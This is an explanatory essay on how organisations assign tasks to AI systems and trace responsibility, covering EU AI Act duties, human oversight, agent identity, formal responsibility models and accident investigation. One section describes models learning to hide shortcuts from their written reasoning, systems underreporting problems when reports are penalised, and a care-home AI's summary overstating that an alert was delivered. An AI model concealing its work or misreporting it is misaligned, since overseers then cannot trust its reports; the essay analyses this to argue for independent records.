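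Of the three tasks, risk evaluation needs the most transparency. A borrower who learns that her risk of default is 12% has nothing to compare the figure with, and under the SCHUFA cases she may have a legal right to an explanation. The bank therefore needs a way to show which of her data raised or lowered the score, though not a full account of how the model works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

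The EU AI Act turns parts of these tests into legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk, and divides those duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets them out in full. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring system is both a provider and a deployer. The task owner will usually belong to the deployer.

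Nannini and colleagues' list of high-risk systems includes those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A hospital monitor can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. The invoice system is probably not high-risk, since it only looks for duplicates.

The most relevant articles here are the European Commission's *Article 12* on logs, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 26* on use by deployers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces a related duty to keep the logs.

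| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, override it and bring it to a safe stop |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use; give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

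Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed areas, such as credit, makes or helps make a decision about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

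The provider's duties and the deployer's depend on each other. A bank cannot make up for a missing override function by training its staff, and the function is useless if the bank gives it to someone who is not allowed to use it.

The Act is less exact about what the logs should contain. They have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) objects that current logs mostly cover system events, such as inputs, outputs and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A log of system events could show that a score appeared on a loan officer's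 screen but not whether the officer had the authority to reject it.

Nannini and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the duty of oversight. They think a provider can demonstrate effective oversight only with a record of each proposed action, the notice sent to the person in charge, and that person's decision and reasons. Article 14 does not mention such records, so they are reading a good deal into it. Keeping the records is still good advice for a task owner, because without them nobody can tell a careful approval from an automatic one.

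Six months is also too short for some tasks. A bank that estimates the risk that a borrower will default within three years has to keep its estimates for at least that long to check their calibration. The Act allows for this by requiring a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", of at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise.

### When the duties apply

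None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

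| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use (Annex III), such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, products under other EU safety laws (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the duties apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, so a bank could start using an old scoring system in 2029 without meeting these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Commission could also limit the rules on logs and oversight for a hospital monitor if other product laws give equal protection.

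The exemption makes version records legally important. A provider that relies on it will need to show that the design has not changed significantly, which will be difficult if the system has been learning or drifting for years.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot lawfully market high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace, because the providers could not show that these agents still meet the Act's requirements. They wrote in April, before the requirements were postponed, and described them as already binding. Their interpretation of the requirements still holds, but most systems will not have to meet them before December 2027.

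The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this. Article 26 still separately requires competent overseers, so a bank must be able to explain why the person overseeing its scoring system is competent to do so.

### What overseers must be able to do

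A system that offers every function in Article 14 can still have ineffective oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding standard. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity and judges it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to make the action effective.

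They describe three levels of ambition. The first is handover, in which the overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If the care home's night system crashes at three in the morning, the assistant can take over only if she knows which residents were out of bed. The second, detecting errors, is harder because the system is still running and its output may look normal. The third and most demanding is synergy, in which the person corrects the system's errors, leaves its good work alone, and achieves more with it than either could alone. A hospital should not assume that it will reach synergy, because people working with AI fell short of it on average in the experiments that Li and colleagues cite.

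An overseer's options also depend on when she looks. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who checks the tool's report on a patient in real time can correct it before anyone acts on it. A safety officer who continuously watches the results of many scans cannot protect that patient, but she may notice that the tool has begun to miss more bleeds, which the radiologist could easily overlook because she sees too few cases. A senior radiologist who audits past decisions can find out what went wrong in each and propose changes, but too late to help those patients.

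Real-time review suits decisions that are hard to reverse, if someone has time to do it. Continuous monitoring is essential for a risk evaluator, because its calibration can be judged only over many cases. Review afterwards takes the least effort and may be enough for reversible work such as holding invoices, but it relies entirely on the records. Gaube and colleagues expect most organisations to need several layers of oversight, with different people in each, and want the organisation to assign every layer explicitly. Their framework comes from discussions among specialists, so it is more useful as a list of questions than as evidence that a particular arrangement works.

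### Tying an agent to an owner

An agent is harder to control when it deals with other organisations. A supplier that receives an order from an AI agent may not know whose agent it is, how much it may spend or whether its permission has expired. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-part identity for agents that would provide such information.

- An algorithmic fingerprint ties the identity to a particular model. It uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
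- A behavioural fingerprint records how the agent normally performs, so that others can notice if someone has secretly swapped the model.
- A cryptographic identity lets the agent prove with a digital signature that it is the registered agent and not an impostor.
- A delegation ties its actions to a responsible human, within set limits and for a set time.

Suppose a manager authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to £5,000 by 31 March. The supplier's software could check the delegation and reject an order for £6,000, or one that arrives on 1 April. Before dealing with the agent, outsiders could then check the task owner's name and the expiry date, which would otherwise appear only in the company's own files.

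The proposal is strongest on permissions and weakest on changes of version. A behavioural check can detect a swapped model only if the difference affects something the check measures. A fingerprint of the model would also miss changes elsewhere, such as a new alarm cut-off or a bed sensor that someone has moved. A valid delegation proves that a person granted the permission, but not that she is paying attention to how the agent uses it.

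Many task owners could use something simpler. Ramil and colleagues want identities that need no central register because they have in mind agents that people can copy quickly and that trade on platforms whose operators have no reason to trust one another. A hospital already has a register of staff and equipment, so it can issue its AI monitor an ordinary access credential that names an owner and expires on a fixed date.

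### Whether the system's own account can be the record

Language models can describe their work fluently, and many write out their reasoning before they act, but these accounts may be incomplete records of the work. Schmalbach's coding agents, for example, described the remaining risks only when their instructions asked them to.

Training could also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applies to the reasoning as well. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or just by not mentioning them. If it learns not to mention them, anyone who reads only the reasoning will think the problem is solved. That is a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

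Even when training does not penalise a model's reasoning, the reasoning may be incomplete, because the model may fail to mention a shortcut even if nothing in its training rewarded the omission. If a task owner rejects work whenever the system reports a problem, and someone uses her decisions to train the system, it may report fewer problems even though just as many occur.

The system's account of its reasoning is still worth keeping as one of its outputs. If the auditor finds a shortcut mentioned there, she has good reason to investigate, but she learns very little from finding none and then needs evidence from another source.

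### What to record from outside

Each part of the record should therefore come from a source other than the AI system's description of its own work. Ordinary software can produce most of the record automatically, and the AI system should not have permission to edit or delete it.

| What to record | Where the record should come from |
|---|---|
| What the system received, and when | The sensors or databases that supplied the data |
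| What it put out or did | The software that delivers its messages or carries out its actions |
| Its version, settings and permissions | The tools that install and configure it, after every change and at fixed intervals |
| The assignment in force | The task owner's dated copy |
| Whom it told | Delivery receipts from the phone or message service |
| What that person decided, and why | The person's own entry |
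| What happened in the end | Later evidence, such as repayments, diagnoses or a nurse's notes |

The last row matters because the rest of the record can show that a system followed its assignment without showing whether its estimates or alarms were any good.

Recording everything and keeping it forever would be a mistake, particularly in people's bedrooms. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish authority wants an agent's memory kept separate for different users and purposes, with strict time limits and a way to erase personal data. Similar limits make sense for logs. The care home could keep the time of each alert for several years but delete the sound recordings within days, unless there has been an accident.

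Suppose a resident falls at 3:02 and nobody comes until six. In its summary for the manager, the night system writes that it "alerted the night assistant promptly". The sensor logged the fall and the alert software sent a message at 3:03, but the phone service has no delivery receipt. The manager should rely on the phone service's record over the summary. The system may have based its sentence on all the information it had, which showed that a message was sent but not whether it arrived.

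## Whether separate tasks add up to a responsible system

Suppose the care home's brochure had promised "a responsible night-care system". The sensors, the alert software and the assistant all had clear tasks, and the manager had tested each of them. A delivery receipt might show where the message about the fall got lost, but the resident's family may also ask whether clear tasks and testing were enough to make the promise true.

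Whether separate tasks add up to a responsible system depends on what "system-level responsibility" means. The term refers to responsibility claimed for a whole arrangement rather than one part of it, and people use it to make at least three different claims.

| Claim | What it means in the care home |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The AI system as a whole does its job, from the bed sensor to the assistant's phone, as often as its standard requires |
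| Duty | The home, its staff and the AI system together provide the care that the home owes its residents |
| Answerability | The AI system itself answers for what happens to the residents |

How well a system monitors residents does not by itself determine whether a care home meets its duties. A home with poor sensors can still meet them if a care assistant checks on everyone every hour. Another home's system might never miss a fall, yet the home breaches its duties if it records residents in their bedrooms without permission. No one would hold the software itself accountable in either home.

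### Two vehicles at a crossing

Computer scientists who study groups of autonomous agents have worked out when a group can be responsible for something that no member can achieve alone. One such case is the crossing that Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe, where red and blue driverless vehicles can each go or stop.

| | Red goes | Red stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue goes** | They crash | Blue gets across, and red can follow |
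| **Blue stops** | Red gets across, and blue can follow | Nobody has moved |

In this account, an agent or group has forward-looking responsibility for a result if it can bring the result about no matter what others do. Only the two vehicles together can guarantee safe passage, so they hold that responsibility as a pair. If they crash, each vehicle is responsible, because either could have prevented the crash by stopping.

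Yazdanpanah and colleagues also consider what the vehicles knew. Red may be unable to judge blue's speed, but that doesn't excuse it, because stopping would have prevented the crash however fast blue was going. Getting both vehicles across takes more knowledge, and that knowledge can be split among a group's members so that none of them can act on it. In the care home, the night system may have detected that the resident in room 12 has fallen, while only the assistant knows that lifting him takes two people. Together they have enough information to conclude that a second assistant is needed, but nobody will call one until they share it.

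A system can therefore be responsible for a task that none of its parts could be responsible for. But being able to take turns meets only the ability condition for task responsibility. Someone still has to assign the job to the pair, set a standard, and provide a rule about who goes first.

Having each vehicle avoid being at fault would not be enough. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) uses a similar junction, where one vehicle doesn't know whether the other has already crossed. It shows that agents can often prevent a bad outcome, even without communicating, if each avoids plans that might make it responsible for that outcome. This prevents a crash at the junction, but the surest way for a vehicle to avoid responsibility for a crash is never to move. A manufacturer that judged each vehicle only by the crashes it could have prevented might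 end up with two vehicles that stay safe by never crossing.

### Factories on a river

Sometimes a group's actions lead to a bad outcome and every member can blame someone else. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies such cases using a strict definition, under which an agent is responsible for a broken rule if it had an action that would have guaranteed compliance whatever the other agents did. The paper's example is two factories, A and B, on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant kills the fish.

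If A has 20 kg, B has 10 kg and both dump their loads, only A is responsible, because only A could have saved the fish by holding back. If each has 10 kg and both dump it, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish. But if each has 20 kg and they decide at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, since the other may dump its load anyway. If the fish die, nobody is responsible under the definition. Jiang and Naumov call the set of such outcomes the responsibility gap.

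The gap shrinks if the factories decide in turn. Suppose A goes first and B sees A's choice. Let *a* and *b* stand for their choices and *γ* for the rule that the fish must live. When the fish die, A is responsible if ∃*a* ∀*b* *γ*, meaning A had a choice that would have kept the fish alive whatever B chose. B is responsible if ∃*b* *γ*, given A's actual choice.

| A | B | Fish | Responsible for the deaths | Responsible for the gap |
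|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | Live | – | – |
| Holds back | Dumps | Die | B | – |
| Dumps | Holds back | Die | Nobody | A |
| Dumps | Dumps | Die | Nobody | A |

The last column gives Jiang and Naumov's proposed solution. A could not guarantee that the fish would live, but by holding back, it could have guaranteed that B would be responsible if they died. A therefore has second-order responsibility, which means it is responsible for nobody being responsible for the deaths.

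The same paper gives a less formal example that is closer to assigning tasks. A conference reviewer who ignores a paper assigned to her is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair has second-order responsibility. A task owner who leaves a job unassigned is in the chair's position. If the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement, the same gap in responsibility appears one level up.

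Three factories with 20 kg each may need a third order of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that *n* agents who each act once, in a fixed order, never leave a gap at order *n*, as long as it was possible to keep the rule. The proof works backwards through any series of choices that keeps the rule. If everyone before the last agent has followed the series, the last agent can keep the rule and is responsible for breaking it. If everyone before the second-last agent has followed it, that agent can make sure that either the rule holds or the last agent is responsible. Repeating this step shows that the first agent can always prevent a gap at order *n* − 1.

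The main rival approach assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. Suppose A holds back, then B dumps 20 kg of poison, and later C dumps another 20 kg. B and C could have agreed not to, so they are responsible as a group. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then blame each other. Their own account singles out B, because if B had held back, C alone would have been responsible. This gives a clearer answer, but it seems lenient towards C, which put just as much poison into the river.

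### What the models leave out

Part of the gap comes from the strict definition, under which nobody counts as responsible if A dumps its load and B holds back, even though A killed the fish. Parker and colleagues instead call an agent actively responsible if its action guarantees the outcome, and passively responsible if it could have avoided the outcome given what the others actually did. Dumping 20 kg guarantees that the fish die, so A is actively responsible in both cases where Jiang and Naumov find nobody responsible. An investigator who reports a responsibility gap should therefore state which definition they used.

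None of these definitions amounts to moral responsibility. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) compares formal models with three conditions from moral philosophy. A responsible agent must be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must have caused the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to act otherwise. The crossing and factory models involve causes and opportunities, but neither requires a vehicle or a factory to be able to tell right from wrong.

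Motives are missing too. Dastani and Yazdanpanah imagine a driverless car that turns a corner and hits a pedestrian hidden by a building. The car could have run off the road instead, but its maker had designed it to put its passengers' safety first. They ask whether this excuses the car, and leave real cases to the courts. A court could more usefully ask whether the maker had a good reason for the design.

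The theorem about *n* agents has the same limit. It applies to programs as well as factories, so a scheduling program that acts first may be responsible at the highest order, although it has no duties and no money. The models can help an investigator find the point where a different choice would have changed the outcome, but she still has to find out who made the choice at that point, or who set up the program that made it.

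### How working parts produce a failure

In the factory model, the fish die only if someone pollutes the river, but real systems can fail even when every part does what its designers intended. The engineer Nancy Leveson has built an approach to safety on this point, and *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her summary of it: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that engineers can examine a valve to find out whether it is reliable, but cannot tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe.

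A clear example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Unfolding its legs during the descent produced false signals. The engineers who wrote the software had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other.

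Something similar could happen in the care home. The alert software waits ten minutes before repeating an alert, to avoid wearing out the staff. The assistant's phone silences alerts during calls. Both features are sensible, and the software and phone each pass their tests. But if a resident falls while the assistant is talking to a doctor, the first alert makes no sound, and the software doesn't send another for ten minutes.

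The manager cannot use tests of the separate parts to calculate how often alerts will sound. Suppose that in tests the sensor detects 95% of falls, the software sends 95% of its messages and the phone sounds for 95% of the messages it receives. Alerts would sound for 95% of falls if the parts always failed together, but for only 85% if their failures never coincided. The figure could be even lower in use, because a call can silence the phone and nobody made a call during the tests.

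Sound judgements can also produce a bad result when combined. Suppose a bank has three AI checkers examine each loan and approves it if a majority passes it on every criterion.

| | Income is high enough | Debts are acceptable | Documents are genuine | Checker's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Checker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
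| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

All three checkers would refuse the loan, but the bank approves it. Each may have met its standard, since a standard allows for some mistakes. The problem is the rule for combining their answers, which nobody was assigned to check. This is known as the discursive dilemma, and Jiang and Naumov mention it as a case where it is hard to hold any individual responsible for the group's choice. They report that Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps in responsibility and its fragmentation only if one person decides everything. A bank doesn't have to give one person every decision, but someone should be responsible for the choice of voting rule.

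Adding another safeguard in response to such a problem can make things worse. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly, and that extra safeguards only make such systems more complicated. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan nuclear reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

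Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of duplicate safeguards but find his conclusion too pessimistic, because engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The care home could likewise let alerts sound during calls, which would be simpler than buying a second alert system.

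Leveson's method, STAMP, maps which parts of an organisation and its technology control others and what feedback they get. In the care home, such a map would show that the alert software gets no feedback on whether anyone went to the resident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the method will be as useful for AI systems. It also warns that a period without problems does not prove a system is safe, so the home's good record last winter would not have been enough to justify the brochure.

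### Room for what nobody foresaw

Even a well-designed system has gaps between its tasks. The manager can fix every unassigned or duplicated job she can think of, and a pipe can still burst in the corridor at two in the morning. The night system has no task concerning water and the assistant's list doesn't mention pipes, but a good assistant will move the residents anyway.

In *Institutionally Divided Moral Responsibility* (1999), the philosopher Henry Richardson describes the kind of responsibility she needs, which covers "some range of concerns over some range of the future". One of his examples is watching his nieces while they swam. No list of instructions could cover everything that might go wrong in the water, so whoever takes on such a responsibility needs the discretion to decide what it requires. Richardson had argued earlier that people make general norms more specific as they meet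 new cases, and in this paper he asks who should do this.

An AI system in a care home can be given the task of reporting a fall within a minute, but not the task of keeping residents safe overnight, because there is no standard for deciding whether that was done. If a pipe bursts, a language model might have excellent suggestions, and the home should not ignore them. But moving frail residents in the middle of the night means weighing one duty to them against another, so the home should give that decision to someone who can answer for it.

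Dulac and colleagues point out that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring procedures, and that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to an accident by following theirs. But discretion can also cause accidents when people improvise without knowing what others are doing. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, separate groups made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without realising how those decisions affected one another. The ferry is a less clear-cut example than the spacecraft, because someone had also left its doors open.

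Aircraft carriers partly solve this problem by letting even the lowest-ranking sailor call off a landing, but not order one. The care home could similarly let the assistant call in extra staff whenever she thinks it necessary, but require the manager's agreement before anyone switches off a sensor. This works only if one option is clearly safer.

People with discretion will sometimes disagree, so someone also has to settle whose decision stands. Richardson calls this a second-order division of responsibility. For example, the US Supreme Court has a central role in determining how far parents may control their children's religious upbringing when this conflicts with the public interest in raising just citizens. In a care home, a senior nurse on call can be enough to settle disagreements.

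### Why teams of language models fail

Teams of AI agents are well suited to studying these problems, because their makers can give every agent a written role and record everything the agents tell one another. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a study of more than 1,600 such records from seven software frameworks in which several language-model agents share a job, such as writing a program. The researchers identified 14 types of failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports that the study's annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled the full collection.

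The 14 types fall into three groups. Li and colleagues match each group to a place where checks could help.

| Group | Examples | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys its task or role, or does not know when to stop | The instructions given to each agent |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent drifts off the task or ignores what another told it | The points where one agent hands work to another |
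| Task verification | Nobody checks a result properly, or a check approves a wrong one | The criteria for finishing the job |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of the failures, disobeying task instructions 11.8%, and approving wrong results 9.1%. These figures match Cemri and colleagues' so closely that they should not count as a second measurement.

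The newer paper adds its own comparison of failed and successful runs, using agents that investigate a problem and diagnose its cause. Wrong verification was far more common in the failed runs. This supports having a good final check, but less strongly than it seems to, because a check can only approve a wrong answer if the team has produced one.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because an organisation of capable members can still fail if its structure is bad. In the later *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the most accurate of the three models, Gemini 3 Flash, also had the fewest failures of the kinds they describe, so better models do seem to help, even if structure still matters.

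*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two teams that were badly structured, even though each agent did roughly what its role required. Both teams had to estimate probabilities. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, the agents criticised one another's views until a minority that had been right gave way.

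*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) accepts that the whole team matters more than the ability of any one agent, and tries to make the team reliable by giving several agents the same small step and taking the consensus. This should work well against random errors. It works much less well when all the agents misread an instruction, and language models often make the same mistakes. Dulac and colleagues describe a mechanical version of this problem. An airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off all three new oil plugs.

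Other studies have extended the Berkeley work, though each has limits. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in agent discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It left out successful runs, so it cannot show how often teams communicate just as badly and still get the right answer. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the Berkeley categories to teams that learn to organise themselves. These teams can settle on different structures depending on their training data and on chance, so a task owner who retrains a team should test the whole team again.

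The most worrying evidence comes from an AI agent system in everyday use. *When Errors Become Narratives* analyses 22 incidents in which no task visibly failed and every automatic detector reported normal operation. People discovered the problems hours to months later. Because the incidents come from a single system, they cannot show how common such failures are. But benchmark studies would mostly miss these failures, because they usually record a failure as a wrong answer or an unfinished task.

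### Who leads the collaboration

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that people and machines can form a team that succeeds or fails as a whole, but denies that this makes the machines responsible for the result. He thinks a driverless car is a fairly sophisticated agent that pursues goals, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop it or change its software. But it lacks what he calls responsible agency, the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change them in response.

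Nyholm argues that people stand in much the same relation to their machines as adults do to children whose work they start and supervise. In one of his examples, a parent asks a small child to rake the leaves and supervises the work. The parent and child are raking the leaves together, even if the child does most of it. In another, an adult gets a child to help rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, and so is responsible.

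This view leaves open which people are responsible. Nyholm discusses two accidents from 2016. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and its driver died, Tesla insisted that its customers were always in control. Nyholm's explanation is that engineers supervise a car like Google's, whereas the driver is supposed to supervise the Tesla. To find the responsible people, he suggests asking:

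- who supervises the machine;
- who can start it, take over from it or stop it;
- whose preferences it follows;
- who is best placed to observe what it does;
- who understands, at least in outline, how it works.

In the care home, the assistant can best observe the night system, the manager can stop it and chooses its settings, and the maker understands how it works. The questions therefore identify three parties without dividing the responsibility among them. Nyholm admits that dividing it is difficult when a customer sets the goal and a company decides how the machine pursues it.

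One part of his argument is weaker now. A car in 2017 could not discuss the reasons for its actions, but a language model can defend its actions fluently and change them when someone criticises them. People dispute whether it understands the criticism, so this test no longer separates machines from people as clearly as it did. His argument about who starts and supervises the work does not depend on the machine being unable to talk.

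This depends on the supervision being real. Tesla's position is reasonable only if a driver can notice a problem and take over in time. An employee who has to oversee 600 refunds an hour can't properly supervise them, so more of the responsibility falls on whoever designed her job. Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control, update or at least stop, and accepts that there may be responsibility gaps when people can't do any of these.

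### What each claim needs

The care home can justify the reliability claim by testing the whole job. It needs a standard for the result, such as an alert that the assistant can hear within a minute of a fall, as well as standards for the sensor, the software and the phone. The manager can then stage falls with a weighted dummy on ordinary nights, including during phone calls and changes of shift. If she wants to be 95% confident that at least 95% of falls will lead to such an alert, she needs 59 successes in a row. The tests apply only to the arrangement she used, so she has to repeat them after changing a part or how the parts connect.

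For the duty claim to hold, the system must be reliable, every duty must rest with a person or an institution that has the means to fulfil it, and someone must oversee the whole system with enough discretion to deal with problems such as a burst pipe. Li and colleagues add that news of a problem must reach someone who can act on it. Organisations have long experience with such arrangements. *Infrastructures of Responsibility* (2006) counts the division of labour, bureaucracy and methods of accountability among the "technologies of organisation" that have transformed social and political life.

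Under these conditions, an AI system's tasks can help the home meet its duties, but completing the tasks does not prove that the home has met them. The home may have taken reasonable care even though one fall went unnoticed. It may also have been negligent on a night when every device met its standard, if the manager knew that one assistant could not look after thirty residents.

Leveson's argument could instead be used to defend the answerability claim. If a whole can be safe or unsafe in a way that no part is, perhaps it can also be answerable when none of its parts is. A company can answer for outcomes that no single employee could have brought about because it has property, legal standing and members who can speak for it. It does not acquire any of these by completing many tasks.

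Likewise, if the manager gave the night system a hundred more tasks and it passed every test, she would have good evidence that it does a very large job well. She would need different evidence to show that it should answer for a resident's death, such as evidence that it acts voluntarily and can understand a moral demand, or that a legislature has made it a legal person.

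## When a task is not done: tracing the failure and finding who answers

After an accident, an investigator can often find fairly quickly that an AI system failed at its task. Determining who should answer for the harm usually takes longer, and a company may be tempted to stop at the first finding. Porter and colleagues offer a procedure for continuing the investigation and demonstrate it on their invented collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one.

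### A collision at sea

An operator on shore is controlling a crewless cargo ship as it sails between two ports. She sees that it is going to hit another ship, but the connection fails before she can change its course or speed. The crewless ship detects the failure and switches to autonomous operation, so its AI collision-avoidance system now has to prevent the collision.

The system identifies obstacles by combining data from cameras, radar, echo sounders and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The designers trained the system to cope with one poor source of data, but the images are extremely bad, and the other ship may also be at an unusual angle or partly behind a wave. The system does not classify the ship in time and never calculates how to avoid it.

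The other ship's crew expect the crewless ship to follow the international rules for preventing collisions. Their tracking equipment shows its position, course and speed, but not what it will do next. By the time they realise it won't turn, they cannot get out of its way. Several of them die, and a large amount of fuel spills into the sea.

### Whether the system failed at its task

Someone had assigned the system the task of avoiding collisions, and the international rules provide a standard. It is less obvious that the system was able to do it, since perhaps no system could have recognised the ship through those lenses. But a task holder needs to be able to do the task in the conditions the assignment covers, and it can have that ability and still fail on a particular occasion. Rain and salt are normal at sea, the designers had prepared the system for poor images, and it had other sensors,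 so it held the task and failed at it.

The answer would change if the written assignment had allowed the system to take control only when its cameras were clean. In that case, the ship should not have been relying on the system while its cameras were dirty, and the investigator would have to ask who let the ship sail.

### Causes, roles, liability and moral responsibility

Porter and colleagues first choose one outcome to explain, because the deaths and the fuel spill may have different causes and involve different duties. They choose the deaths, then go through the events four times.

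Investigators first look for causes without ranking them. The system's failure to classify the ship shortly before the collision was a cause, and so was the manufacturer's much earlier decision that the system was safe to install. An investigator could test whether the salt on the lenses mattered by replaying the recorded data with clean images in place of the dirty ones. If the system then recognises the ship in time, the dirty lenses made the difference. If it fails again, the problem probably lies in the training or the other sensors.

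Many of the causes in this case are omissions, which are difficult to identify without knowing people's roles. Nobody cleaned the cameras, but the ship owner's omission matters because the owner was supposed to have them cleaned. Porter and colleagues allow an investigator to begin with roles instead of causes, which may be the better order when an accident consists mostly of omissions.

The second pass adds everyone's roles. The collision-avoidance system has only its task, while Porter and colleagues assume that six other parties had legal duties.

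| Party | Connection with the collision | What the inquiry still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Communications provider | The link to the shore failed | Did it supply suitable equipment and maintain the service? |
| Operator on shore | Sent no signal to change course | Could she have warned the other ship in another way? |
| Ship's owner | The cameras were dirty | Did it arrange for adequate inspection and cleaning? |
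| Ship's manufacturer | Installed the cameras and judged the avoidance system safe | Did it explain how to maintain the cameras, and could it have foreseen a fatal mistake? |
| Camera manufacturer | Its cameras became covered in salt | Did it allow for regular exposure to seawater? |
| Maker of the avoidance system | The system did not classify the ship | Did it prepare the system for foreseeable conditions? |

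We can't answer any of these questions just by knowing that the system failed. More than one party may also be at fault. For example, the owner may have neglected the cameras, and the manufacturer may have given the owner no instructions for cleaning them. Porter and colleagues leave out regulators and certification bodies to keep their diagrams manageable, but a real inquiry would also have to ask who approved the ship for autonomous operation.

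The third pass is about legal liability. For a negligence claim, the investigator asks whether each party breached its duty and whether the breach caused the deaths. Tracing the avoidance system's mistake back to a particular person or company may be extremely complicated, so the families may prefer to sue over the cameras, where fault is easier to prove. Porter and colleagues assume for illustration that a claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds. That would not show that the manufacturer was the most at fault, because lawyers look for the claim they are most likely to win. Anyone trying to prevent another collision therefore has to keep investigating after the families win their case.

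Under British regulations, a ship's owner can also be guilty of a criminal offence if the ship breaks the collision rules, even if the owner did not intend it, unless the owner took all reasonable precautions. An owner who proves that the avoidance system broke the rules therefore also proves part of the prosecution's case.

On the last pass, the investigator considers moral responsibility by asking what each party could control and foresee. The operator could not send a signal without a connection, so the missing signal is not her fault. But if she could have raised an alarm with the other crew and did not, she may be to blame for that separate omission. The owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could probably have foreseen the danger of leaving them dirty. The manufacturer's responsibility is harder to judge. It knew that a system trained on examples would fail to recognise some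 obstacles, but the investigator has to decide whether it should have expected this to kill someone.

### What to do with a system that fails

People can correct, restrict, retrain or remove an AI system that has failed at its task, and the best choice depends on the cause. If the replay shows that clean lenses would have prevented the collision, the ship's owner can correct the system by fitting lens washers and an alarm for dirty cameras. If the system cannot cope with some conditions, the owner can restrict its use, for example by keeping the ship in port when the forecast is for heavy rain.

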